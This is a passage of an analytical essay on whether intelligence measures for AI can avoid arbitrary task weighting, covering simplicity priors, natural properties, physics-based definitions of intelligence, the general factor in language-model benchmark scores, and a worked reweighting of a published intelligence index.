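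"Green" seems simpler to us because the definition of "grue" mentions observation. But people who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which covers observed blue things and unobserved green ones, would define "green" as grue if observed and bleen if not, so they would find "green" more complicated. Neth applies the point to programs. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter, and after ten zeros Solomonoff's method might well predict a one.

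Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more successful predictions. This probably describes how people choose their words. But it makes the right language depend on human history, so it can't supply a natural weighting.

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis proposed that the difference lies in the world itself. He accepted that the members of any collection share some property, if only that of belonging to it. But he held that a small minority of properties are natural, in the sense that things which share them really resemble one another and behave alike because of it. Mass and electric charge are the usual examples. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to the perfectly natural ones. Green is not very natural by this standard, but it is more natural than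 grue.

Lewis used natural properties to repair a theory on which the laws of nature belong to whichever true account of the world best combines simplicity with information. The problem was that someone could invent a predicate, F, that applies only to things in worlds where the whole of physics is true, and then state all of physics in three words, "Everything is F." To prevent this, Lewis required the basic terms of the account to name natural properties. Hibbard's rigged machine, which runs a chosen environment when its program is a single 1, similarly hides all the complexity in one basic term.

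If Lewis is right, there is a reason to reject Hibbard's machine that doesn't rest on anyone's preferences. But that reason alone doesn't settle which reference machine to use. Mass and charge are not instructions in a programming language, and many computable environments contain nothing that corresponds to either. Even with an agreed list of basic terms, someone has to choose a grammar and decide how many bits each term takes. In the earlier example of the maze and the card game, changing each length by three bits was enough to reverse the ranking of two agents.

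It is also unclear why a reasoner should prefer natural properties. Lewis's answer is about how we interpret minds. When we work out what people believe from what they do, we should, other things being equal, assume they expect emeralds to be green, not grue. On this view, preferring natural properties is part of having recognisable beliefs at all. That may be true, but it doesn't make the next emerald any more likely to be green. Anyone who argues that it does has to appeal to the facts about emeralds, or to the physical laws behind them.

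### From likely worlds to intelligence

If one of these arguments works and simple worlds are more likely, then an agent's universal intelligence is, up to a constant factor, its expected reward in a world drawn at random. That would be useful to know, but calling it the machine's intelligence requires a further argument. Legg and Hutter give a reason for caution when they remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

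Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that optimal intelligence may be just optimal inference combined with optimal decisions. This excludes the bacteria if they succeed without inferring anything. But it describes the ideal case, and two agents that fall short of it will usually do so in different ways. To rank them, we have to decide how much each failure matters.

How much a situation should count in a test doesn't normally depend on its likelihood alone. Engine failures are rare, but airlines test pilots on them thoroughly because the consequences are serious. In universal intelligence, the total reward in any environment can't exceed 1, so a disaster can't count for more than a lost game of chess. People can want rare disasters to count for more and still accept everything that Solomonoff's defenders say about which worlds are likely.

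Another of Legg and Hutter's examples shows that the more intelligent choice can fail. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note, and one who says no loses it. After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player will say yes every time. But the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the more intelligent answer, because it was the one most likely to succeed given what the player knew. This is why they want agents to benefit, on average, from following Occam's razor.

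This gives the weights a different purpose, which is to ensure that a certain kind of reasoning scores well whether or not simple worlds are common. Many other weightings would also do that, including one that left out the search problems where only luck matters. Favouring that kind of reasoning also needs a justification. Legg and Hutter say that people generally consider it rational to use Occam's razor, and that intelligence tests treat 10 as the correct answer after 2, 4, 6, 8, but those are facts about what people regard as good thinking.

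A norm of good reasoning need not be a value judgement if it is only advice about how to reach a goal. "Prefer simple hypotheses if you want accurate predictions" is a factual claim, much like "close the window if you want to keep warm". Sterkenburg objects that Solomonoff's theorem doesn't establish this claim. Many people would go further and say that answering 58 is unreasonable whatever number comes next, which is a criticism of the person who gives that answer. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that science depends on value judgements throughout, because coherence, plausibility and simplicity are themselves values, though he did not think this made them subjective.

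If Putnam is right, weighting by simplicity expresses a value, though one that almost anyone who makes predictions has reason to share. This makes it a better basis for agreement than a company's list of chores or a nursing school's syllabus. But that reason applies only to beliefs about the world, while universal intelligence also weights goals by their simplicity.

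## Taking the measure from the physical world

Müller's argument against a privileged reference machine applies to methods that treat all encodings alike. Physics might give a reason to prefer some encodings over others, because real materials carry out some computations faster than others. A weighting could also come from the environments that exist in the world. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers went further and defined intelligence as a physical quantity, in units such as bits per joule. All these proposals also need a source of goals, because the laws of physics describe what will happen without defining success.

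### Physics as the reference machine

In *Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics* (1999), Deutsch, Ekert and Lupacchini argue that computation is a physical process, and that we know what computers can do only because we know some physics. They treat Turing's idea of a universal computer as a claim about the world, that someone could build one machine able to imitate any physical process, given enough energy and memory.

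Their main example is a half-silvered mirror. A photon that hits it turns up on either of two paths with equal probability, whichever path it arrived on, so the result looks like a coin toss. But when a photon meets two such mirrors in a row, the result is always the opposite of the input. Two mirrors together perform the logical operation "not", so each performs a kind of half-"not" that ordinary logic lacks. Quantum computers use such operations to save work. Suppose a function turns one bit into another, and we want to know whether it gives the same answer for 0 as for 1. An ordinary computer has to evaluate the function twice, while a quantum computer can do it once. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that could factor large numbers efficiently.

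This matters much for a task weighting only if the weighting counts running time. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though sometimes very slowly, so the shortest programs for a task on the two machines differ in length by at most a constant. Physics therefore does little to settle the weighting 2^-K, which ignores running time. It could make a large difference to Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. If a program takes 2⁸⁰ steps on an ordinary computer and an equally short one takes 2³⁰ on a quantum computer, the task's complexity falls by 50 bits and its weight rises about a million billion times. Physics also counts against some machines. Deutsch and colleagues remark that Turing's original machine would be so slow that nobody would build it except for fun. The same is true of BF, the language in Legg and Veness's test, which also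 works along a tape one cell at a time.

But physical law still allows a great many machines. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick note in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) that NAND gates are universal building blocks for digital computers and that NOR gates would do as well. Hibbard's rigged machine is also physically possible. A manufacturer could wire a chip so that the one-bit program 1 starts a game of chess, and the chip could be as fast as any other. We could penalize each machine for the material it contains, but the penalty would hardly affect this one, because a chess program takes up almost no room on a modern chip.

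### Locality, symmetry and low-order polynomials

Lin and colleagues mainly ask why neural networks work as well as they do. A greyscale photograph with a million pixels and 256 shades can take 256^1,000,000 forms. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would have to list a probability for each form, which would take far more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. Yet networks with only thousands or millions of parameters tell them apart quite well.

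Their explanation starts with how the data arise. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a picture shows a cat in terms of the probability that a cat would produce that picture. The negative logarithm of the second probability plays the same mathematical role as energy does in physics, and the energy of a physical system is often a simple function. It tends to be a low-order polynomial, which multiplies only a few variables together at a time. It is also often local, so each part interacts only with its neighbours, and symmetric, so the same rule holds everywhere.

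A rough calculation for the million-pixel picture shows how much each property saves. A polynomial that multiplies at most two pixels together has about 500 billion coefficients. If each pixel interacts only with its four nearest neighbors, about four million remain. If the same rule also holds across the whole picture, five are enough. Real photographs need more than five, but far fewer than 256^1,000,000.

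Neural networks suit this kind of structure. Four artificial neurons can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy, so a modest network can compute a low-order polynomial. Depth reduces the number of neurons needed. Multiplying 20 numbers takes about a million neurons in a single layer, but only about 80 in a deeper network that multiplies two numbers at a time. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on deep learning, also treats locality and compositionality, the building of wholes out of parts, as key principles.

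This argument goes further than the general evidence that common patterns are simple, because it specifies the kinds of simplicity and traces them to physical law. It gives a good reason to put little weight on patternless tables, but no way to divide the weight among the remaining tasks. Lin and colleagues describe these as the data sets "we care about for machine learning". Their examples are natural images, sounds, drawings and text, but people make drawings and text, and choose which photographs to take.

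The split in Bayes' theorem also marks the limit of what physics explains. Optics and biology govern how a cat produces a pattern of pixels, but they don't determine which question to ask about them. Given the same photograph, someone could ask whether the cat is ill, who owns it, or whether the picture is funny. Lin and colleagues themselves observe that it makes no sense to look for symmetries or polynomials in a variable like "cat".

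### Which part of the world

Legg and Veness wrote that researchers would have to try more reference machines after BF. One candidate is a machine with simple real-world physics built in, so that short programs can describe objects that fall and collide. On an ordinary machine, such worlds take many bits to specify, so they get little weight in universal intelligence. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, give the example of AGI Preschool, a simplified world that Ben Goertzel proposed for teaching and testing AI systems. Its weight would be almost zero. Building in the physics would remove most of that penalty.

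Whoever built the machine would have to decide which part of the world it should resemble. A sample taken evenly by volume would nearly always land in almost empty space, where an agent has little to do. A sample taken evenly over the Earth's history would mostly find microbes. The builder would also have to choose a scale. If the machine's basic objects are molecules, protein folding has a short description and football a very long one, and the reverse is true if they are balls and bodies. Sampling the situations that agents actually face would still require deciding which agents to count, because bacteria face far more situations than people do, and office workers face different ones from fishermen. Statisticians have the same problem when they decide whose shopping a price index should follow.

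Hernández-Orallo and colleagues raise another objection to realistic physics, that a three-dimensional world like ours would be anthropocentric and might still contain no other agents. An agent that did well on Mars, which has ordinary physics, might be helpless among other agents. They cite a comparison in which chimpanzees and human children did about equally well with space, quantities and causes, but the children did better at dealing with others. On most reference machines, environments that contain other agents have almost no weight. The researchers therefore propose weighting environments by the agents that would evolve in them, and call the result the Darwin-Wallace distribution, after the discoverers of natural selection.

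### Evolving the other agents

The construction has six steps.

1. Give every agent the same body, which means the same finite sets of possible actions and observations. Rewards lie between −1 and 1.
2. Define a base environment as a program that takes in the actions of m agents and returns an observation and a reward to each, without favouring any of them. Give each base environment μ the weight 2^-K(μ).
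3. Treat agents as programs too, and give each agent π the weight 2^-K(π).
4. Draw one base environment and m agents independently, with these weights as probabilities, and let them interact.
5. After each round, let each agent die with a probability that falls as its average reward R rises, such as δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where δ and ε are small numbers. Draw new agents to replace the dead.
6. In each round, also replace the base environment with a new one with some small probability c, and keep the agents.

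After i rounds, each agent π has some probability q(π) of being present. The Darwin-Wallace distribution of degree i gives a base environment with a particular set of agents the weight

2^-K(μ) × q(π₁) × q(π₂) × … × q(πₘ)

At degree 0, this is the simplicity weighting applied to agents as well as environments. As the degree i rises, capable agents should become more common, much as mammals are more likely on Earth now than in the Precambrian. To do well at a high degree, a system has to cope with other agents that have survived many rounds and several changes of environment.

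The strength of this effect depends on the settings. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, an agent with a perfect average has a 1% chance of dying in each round, and one with the worst possible average has an 11% chance. The best agents therefore last about 11 times as long as the worst. If each replacement is drawn from the original weighting, no agent can become more than 11 times as common as it was initially. But an agent whose program is 20 bits longer than another's starts out about a million times rarer, so in the long run it would still be at least 95,000 times rarer. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also allow replacements to be drawn from the evolved distribution q, so agents that had become more common would also be chosen more often as replacements.

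They acknowledge that the user still has to choose the degree, the number of agents, the death rule, the rate at which environments change, and reference machines for the environments and the agents. They accept that this gives infinitely many definitions, and that nobody can compute the distribution. They also note that some reference machine would give roughly the same weights through simplicity alone, but finding it would amount to defining the distribution again.

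The result also isn't a sample of life on Earth. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that many species, such as cockroaches and bacteria, outnumber humans although their members adapt poorly as individuals. They give all agents the same body so that sturdiness and size can't help, and they replace the environment so that specialists lose their advantage. Both steps are sensible ways to isolate individual adaptability, but natural selection includes neither. The researchers add them because they already believe that intelligence consists in adaptability.

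The goals come from the base environments, each weighted by 2^-K, so simple reward rules again count for more than complicated ones. The designer also decides whether one agent's reward leaves less for the others, which favours competitors, or whether agents can share it, which favours cooperators. In nature, whether food and shelter can be shared varies from place to place.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest building practical tests in stages. Agents that score well at one stage become part of the environment at the next. The testers remove weak agents and add new ones. Such a test could keep measuring beyond human ability without relying on human language. They acknowledge that a more intelligent system might score below a less intelligent one in the early stages, and hope that reintroducing it later would rank it correctly.

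### Work and information per joule

Every weighting so far adds up an agent's results over environments. Temperature needs no such sum, and five papers from 2025 and 2026 try to define intelligence in a similar way, from a system's physical effects or its internal make-up. Fagan (2025), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, uses the ratio

χ = W / I

W is how much more energy, or other usable physical resource, an agent's surroundings dissipate when it acts than they would have if it had stayed passive. I is the information that the agent processes irreversibly, for example by erasing it, so that nobody could recover the earlier state from the later one. Fagan relies on a generalised form of Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase information. A small intervention scores highly if it sets off something large. Fagan mentions flipping a bit that triggers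 an automated control system, and adding a catalyst to start a reaction.

This is a physical quantity, but it can be hard to recognise as intelligence. An arsonist who drops a match in a dry forest releases an enormous amount of energy after very little thought. A firefighter who puts out a blaze reduces the energy the forest would have released, so W and the score are both negative over the hours of the fire. Fagan's second version of the ratio, for judging an agent on a particular task, counts only the part of W that serves an "externally specified" goal. The firefighter then outranks the arsonist if whoever specifies the goal wants the forest to survive.

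Fagan does offer a rule for deciding where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. The best boundary maximises both χ and a companion ratio, W divided by the information that the agent preserves. Fagan calls this second ratio consciousness, but says it has nothing to do with experience. The rule removes one arbitrary choice if a single boundary maximises both ratios. If they peak at different boundaries, someone has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

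In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) measure learning and control separately, both in bits per joule. For learning, they divide the information that an agent's memory gains about a hidden variable by the energy used. The hidden variable is whatever differs between instances of the environment, such as the layout of a maze. For control, they divide the agent's empowerment by the energy its actions use. Empowerment measures, in bits, how many different outcomes the agent can reliably bring about, so a robot that can move to any of eight distinguishable positions has an empowerment of 3 bits.

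Landauer's principle provides a natural yardstick. At room temperature, it limits a machine that reuses its memory to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi's worked example compares two Pythia language models, one with 410 million parameters and one with a billion. The larger model needs 2.98 bits to encode each token (a word or piece of a word) of a test text, and the smaller one needs 3.44. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 450 million bits. Training it took roughly 4.4 billion more joules, so the extra size saved about 0.1 bits per additional joule.

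That figure, however, depends on the test text being a billion tokens long. If the text had been twice as long, the saving would have doubled while the training energy stayed the same, giving 0.2. Takahashi and Hayashi call the number convention-dependent and use it to show which conventions a report should state. They also prove that a machine can learn using almost no energy if it receives blank memory from outside and nobody counts the energy used to prepare that memory.

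They describe their numbers as "benchmark-relative rather than universal" and say that complex real-world settings may have no unique, objective choice of Z. They advise leaving irrelevant details out of Z, since a benchmark's builder could otherwise inflate scores by adding them. Even with a carefully chosen Z, every bit counts equally, whether it concerns the route to the exit or the colour of the walls. The joule and Landauer's limit fix the unit of measurement but don't determine which information is worth having.

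### Counting outputs and futures

Energy plays no part in the definition that Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes for any physical system:

intelligence density = log N / C

N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the number of bits needed to describe the system. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help describe the other. A table of single-digit multiplication holds 100 answers in about 700 bits, so its density (log N divided by C, with logarithms to base 2) is about 0.01. A program for long multiplication takes about 800 bits and can handle numbers of any length. For two numbers of n digits, log N is about 6.6n, so the density is about 0.8 at 100 digits and 8 at 1,000. Choi says a system knows a domain if its density grows without limit as the domain grows, while a system that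 only memorises has to get bigger to give more answers.

This captures a real difference between a rule and a list. Choi also thinks it makes the measure independent of the observer, because the formula does not depend on whether the outputs are correct. Choi calls a system that generalises widely and gets everything wrong "a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer, not an unintelligent one".

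But without a standard of correctness, the formula gives strange results. A program that copies out the two numbers it receives has at least as many independent outputs as the multiplication program and a shorter description. Its density is therefore higher, and grows without limit as the numbers get longer. To say that this program doesn't know multiplication, we have to say what the right answers are. Choi's informal account does require correct outputs, and treats correctness as relative to a domain. This causes no problem in arithmetic, where mathematicians agree on the answers. For aesthetic judgement and open-ended creative work, Choi accepts that the measure becomes relative to an evaluator, or to the recorded preferences of a group of evaluators.

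Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, puts a standard of this kind into the definition from the start. An intelligent system makes outcomes likely that would otherwise be rare, provided that they are valid. Let V be a set of valid futures that has a small probability δ if the system does nothing, and let P(V) be its probability when the system acts. The score is

(P(V) − δ) / δ

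If the system raises the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, it scores 499. Random behaviour also produces rare events, but most of them aren't valid. In a physical system, validity might mean only that an outcome is physically possible. In biology it might mean that an organism stays alive, and in writing that a text makes sense.

Chattopadhyay proves that a system's model of the world limits this score. Suppose a system can make the valid futures it has identified at most 100 times as likely, and can't make any others more likely. If its model identifies only a tenth of all valid futures, measured by probability, its score can't exceed 9.9. The theorem holds whatever anyone counts as valid, so it is a factual result about why modelling the world is useful.

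To compare people with GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 language model, Chattopadhyay starts from an estimate of about 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences of 3 to 20 words. The valid target is a smaller set of sentences with qualities such as "literary force" and originality. Chattopadhyay puts its size at 10 million by assuming a canon of 2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each. If every interpretable sentence is equally likely under the baseline, the target has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and an expert writer who always hits it scores 5 × 10¹⁴.

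The calculation assumes that the expert always succeeds. GPT-5's score is based on the unpredictability of its prose, an estimated 0.74 bits per character, compared with 0.77 for books from Project Gutenberg. Over 100 characters the difference is 3 bits, so Chattopadhyay gives GPT-5 an eighth of the human score. But unpredictability is a poor guide to literary force, since a page of random letters would be far less predictable than either. The score also depends on the length chosen, and with 200 characters GPT-5 would get a sixty-fourth of the human score.

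The baseline is easier to justify for a gas than for a language, because physicists can calculate what a gas will do if left alone and English sentences have no comparable default behavior. Chattopadhyay suggests several possible baselines for text, including a simpler language model. The scale also includes extreme values that have little to do with writing. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, would score about 10³¹⁴⁶ for a tiny reduction in the entropy of a gas. Chattopadhyay presents such figures as calibrations of the measure and leaves out the resources the demon would need to observe and remember the molecules.

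### Goal, correct, valid and useful

The fifth definition comes from Djordjevic (2026), a critic of the other physical measures. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* argues that because crystals, flames and hurricanes also build up order, a physical measure of intelligence must count only order that is useful to the system. Useful structure, C, is the information in a system's internal state about future conditions that matter for its survival or goal, beyond what its recent observations already reveal. Efficiency is the gain in C divided by the energy dissipated in acquiring it. A separate quantity, adaptive reach, is the system's average success rate over a reference distribution of environments.

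Djordjevic illustrates the idea with three agents that each see two random bits. Only the first bit determines which action keeps an agent alive. One agent stores only the first bit, another stores both, and the third stores only the second. The first two agents each have 1 bit of useful structure, and the third has 0. The agent that stores both bits is less efficient than the one that stores only the first, because it wastes energy on the irrelevant bit.

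Now suppose the second bit determines survival instead. The agent that stored it has 1 bit of useful structure, and the agent that stored the first bit has none. Their ranking has reversed because a different fact about the world now matters, even though nothing inside either agent has changed and each has dissipated the same energy as before.

All five definitions leave choices like this to the user.

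| Definition | What it counts | What the user must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Fagan | Physical work caused, per unit of information irreversibly processed | Time horizon, scale, and the goal in the task version |
| Takahashi and Hayashi | Bits learned, and bits of control, per joule | The variable Z, which energy to include, resolution and time horizon |
| Choi | Logarithm of independent outputs, per bit of description | Domain, level of description, and what is correct |
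| Chattopadhyay | Relative rise in the probability of rare, valid futures | Baseline, what is valid, level of description and resolution |
| Djordjevic | Useful bits gained, per unit of energy dissipated | What is useful, time horizon, and the environments for adaptive reach |

Some of these choices are ordinary scientific conventions. Choi compares choosing a level of description to choosing whether to describe matter as quarks, nuclei or chemical compounds, which nobody considers a flaw in physics. Resolution and time horizon are similar choices. "Goal", "correct", "valid" and "useful" differ because they separate success from failure, and the physical facts about a system don't determine where the line should fall.

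The authors mostly accept this but deny that it is a weakness. Choi says that intelligence is always relative to some domain. Chattopadhyay calls the user's choices "the conditions under which the measurement is meaningful". Djordjevic writes that the criterion of success is not "derived from physics alone" and that some normative element is unavoidable. Djordjevic adds that behavioural definitions also depend on one, through their tasks and rewards.

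They are right that a score can depend on a goal without being subjective. The efficiency of a car engine is the useful work it delivers divided by the energy in its fuel. On a cold day the driver may also want the engine's heat, and if we count that heat as useful, the engine is more efficient. But once we have said what counts as useful, engineers who disagree about the efficiency can settle it by measuring. Similarly, once we have chosen a variable, whether an agent's memory holds information about it is a fact about the agent.

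The difficulty returns when someone wants a single score across many goals. Chattopadhyay's formula for text averages over a distribution of prompts or tasks, and Djordjevic's adaptive reach averages over a distribution of environments. Both are task distributions, and neither paper derives its distribution from physics. Choi instead takes the logarithm of the number of outputs in each domain and adds these up, which also weights tasks. Multiplying 1,000-digit numbers adds about 6,600 bits to the sum, while telling 1,000 diseases apart adds about 10. Few people would call a system that can do only the multiplication more intelligent than one that can do only the diagnosis.

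Independent methods of measuring a natural quantity should also give roughly the same answer, but these definitions can disagree about people and language models. Choi estimates that describing a human brain takes about 10¹⁴ bits and that a language model has about 10¹² parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the model is about a sixth of the size, so it would have about six times the density in a domain where both had the same number of independent outputs. Chattopadhyay's estimate, by contrast, puts the expert human eight times above GPT-5. Both figures are rough, and Choi cares more about how density grows than about its value. The five definitions may measure different things, as fuel economy and top speed do. Djordjevic recommends reporting a profile of several quantities for each system and says the proposal does not provide a complete ranking.

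Survival is probably the best candidate for a goal taken from nature. Djordjevic builds on work by Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, who count information as meaningful to a system if the system needs it to go on existing. This criterion identifies the information relevant to a bacterium swimming towards sugar without relying on anyone's preferences. It works less well for people, who sometimes use their intelligence to risk their lives for others, and it hardly applies to a chess program, which can play just as well if it lets its operator switch it off. For artificial systems, Djordjevic allows the criterion to be a goal or safety constraint that someone specifies from outside.

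## Whether correlated test scores make the weighting unimportant

Even if no task weighting can be shown to be right, the choice might make little difference. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that every test draws on one general ability, which he called g, and on something specific to that test. He later concluded that because g is the same in every test, it hardly matters which tests a psychologist uses to measure it, as long as there are enough of them, a principle he called the "indifference of the indicator". If machines' scores are correlated in the same way, almost any weighting will put the machines in the same order, and whatever their scores have in common looks like a natural quantity.

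### Why totals agree

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from 1 for perfect agreement through 0 for no connection to −1 for perfect opposition. Suppose every test has a variance of 1 and every pair of tests correlates at r. One examiner adds up the scores on n tests, and another adds up the scores on n different ones. Each total then has a variance of n + n(n − 1)r, and the covariance of the two totals is n²r. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

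correlation of the totals = r / (r + (1 − r)/n)

If r is only 0.3, the totals correlate at 0.81 with ten tests each and at 0.96 with 50. The correlation rises with the number of tests because whatever is specific to each test averages out, leaving the part that all the tests share.

Two totals that correlate at 0.96 can still rank systems differently. If scores follow a bell curve, the totals put about one pair of systems in ten in opposite orders, compared with about one in five at a correlation of 0.81. Most of those pairs have similar totals.

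The formula also assumes equal weights. With unequal weights, the sum of the squared weights replaces 1/n. If one task has half the weight, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, the squares add up to a third. However long the list, such a total averages out task-specific variation no more than three equally weighted tests would, and at r = 0.3 two such totals correlate at only 0.56. A simplicity weighting that puts most of its weight on a few environments would have the same problem.

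Logic and mathematics also don't guarantee that r is positive. In the earlier example of eight functions, there are 16 possible predictors. Every predictor is right on exactly one of 000 and 001, so results on those two functions correlate at −1, and results on either are uncorrelated with results on the other six. The average correlation is −1/7, just low enough to give every predictor the same total. Whether scores rise together depends on the tasks people set and the systems they build, so only evidence can establish that they do.

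### One factor among people and language models

The usual way to study these correlations is factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that would account for them. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li report that current research attributes up to nearly half of the variance in people's IQ scores to g, the general factor. If every two tests correlate at 0.45, the totals of two sets of ten tests correlate at 0.89. But Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also describe the psychologist John Carroll's scheme, in which people differ not only in g but also in how well they do on families of tasks, such as those that use working memory, and on single tasks. Researchers disagree about the number and content of the families, and some have long worried that g itself varies with the set of tests.

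Language models show a stronger pattern. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that their general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The tests' average loading on this factor, a measure of how strongly each test reflects it, was 0.81. Ilić and Gignac could not find an acceptable statistical model that used only separate abilities. The model they accepted had the general factor and a second factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

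*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. If we assume that any two such benchmarks correlate at 0.75, the totals of two sets of ten would correlate at 0.97 and would rank about one pair of models in twelve in opposite orders. The paper treats this overlap partly as a fault in the benchmarks, since ten tests of the same thing provide little more information than one.

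Spearman's argument therefore holds up well for models as a whole. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) even describes artificial general intelligence as a reflection of the variance that artificial systems' performances share. On that view, the correlations between tests would determine what to measure, and nobody would have to choose a task weighting in advance.

### Groups of related skills

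However, the formula assumes that all tests correlate equally. When they don't, the weights can matter even if there is a strong factor. Suppose each test is either mathematical or linguistic, with correlations of 0.8 between tests of the same kind and 0.3 between tests of different kinds. One examiner uses eight mathematical tests and two linguistic ones, and the other uses two and eight. In each set, the strongest component accounts for about 69% of the variance, slightly more than Ilić and Gignac's factor did. Yet the two totals correlate at only 0.70 and rank about a quarter of all pairs in opposite orders. Adding more tests in the same proportions would raise the correlation to at most 0.72.

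Language models' skills seem to fall into groups, though studies disagree about which ones. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models using the HELM collection of benchmarks and found three factors, which were comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.51 and 0.43, so changing which factor a weighting favours could easily change how the models rank. With only 29 models, this three-factor structure is much less certain than the results from larger samples. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a general dimension across many benchmarks and a second one on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out, because they were good at working as agents and weaker at vision and mathematics.

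Creativity may be another such group. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains and found that one common factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. After adjustment for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, one factor still accounted for 76.8% of the remaining variance. This suggests that creative skills share something besides reasoning. But if the adjustment removed most of the differences between models, the weight given to creativity would still matter little. And if reasoning was measured imperfectly, the remaining factor would partly reflect general ability.

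In 2024, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt studied how disagreement among a benchmark's tasks affects its rankings, treating the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. The more the tasks disagreed about the order of the models, the more sensitive the overall ranking was to changes that should not matter. For example, when a benchmark combines rankings instead of scores, adding weak models can change the order of the strong ones. Tasks that agree keep the ranking stable but add little to a single task, so a broad test has to include tasks that disagree, and its ranking then depends on how the builder combines them.

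### An index with different weights

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the Intelligence Index, one of the most widely used overall scores. Version 5, from October 2026, weights four categories equally. Artificial Analysis (2026) also named the leading model on each test.

| Category | Test | Weight | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
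| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (tasks across office software) | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
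| Science | CritPt v2 (research-level physics) | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience (facts, and admitting ignorance) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| General | HLE-Diamond (hard questions in many subjects) | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Six models each lead at least one test, so none of the six beats another on every test, and a modest change in the weights is enough to change the order at the top of the table. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 overall and GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, scored 57, but Astra did better in science. Science counts for a quarter of the total, so we can work out each model's average over the other three categories from the published figures. The last column below raises the weight of science to 40% and keeps the other categories in the same proportion to one another.

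| Model | Science | Other three categories | Index, science at 25% | Science at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.8 | 57.4 | 58 | 58.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.6 | 53.8 | 57 | 58.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.4 | 52.5 | 55 | 56.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 38.4 | 48.5 | 46 | 44.5 |

Astra overtakes Opus once science has about 35% of the weight. This figure is rough because the published totals are whole numbers, which means the true crossing point could be anywhere from 25% to 42%, and because Astra's physics score comes from a lower effort setting than its total. Kimi trails the other three models in both columns, so it stays behind them at every weight for science. Reweighting the index this way therefore changes which model is first but preserves the large differences.

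The scale of each test also acts as a weight. AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, like those of chess players, and Artificial Analysis turns them into scores by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 to the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5, as if the test's weight had doubled. Dividing each test's scores by their spread would avoid this choice, but the spread depends on which models took the test.

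An actual revision of the index, rather than a hypothetical reweighting, reversed the order of two models. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on an older version of the index, five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On version 5, Astra scores 57, seven points above the best score that Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives for Fable. The company replaced several tests as well as changing the weights, but dropping a test is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

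Epoch AI's Capabilities Index instead assumes that each model has a single level of ability and each benchmark has its own difficulty, and estimates both from the scores. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167, so there are exceptions to the common factor even in an index that assumes one.

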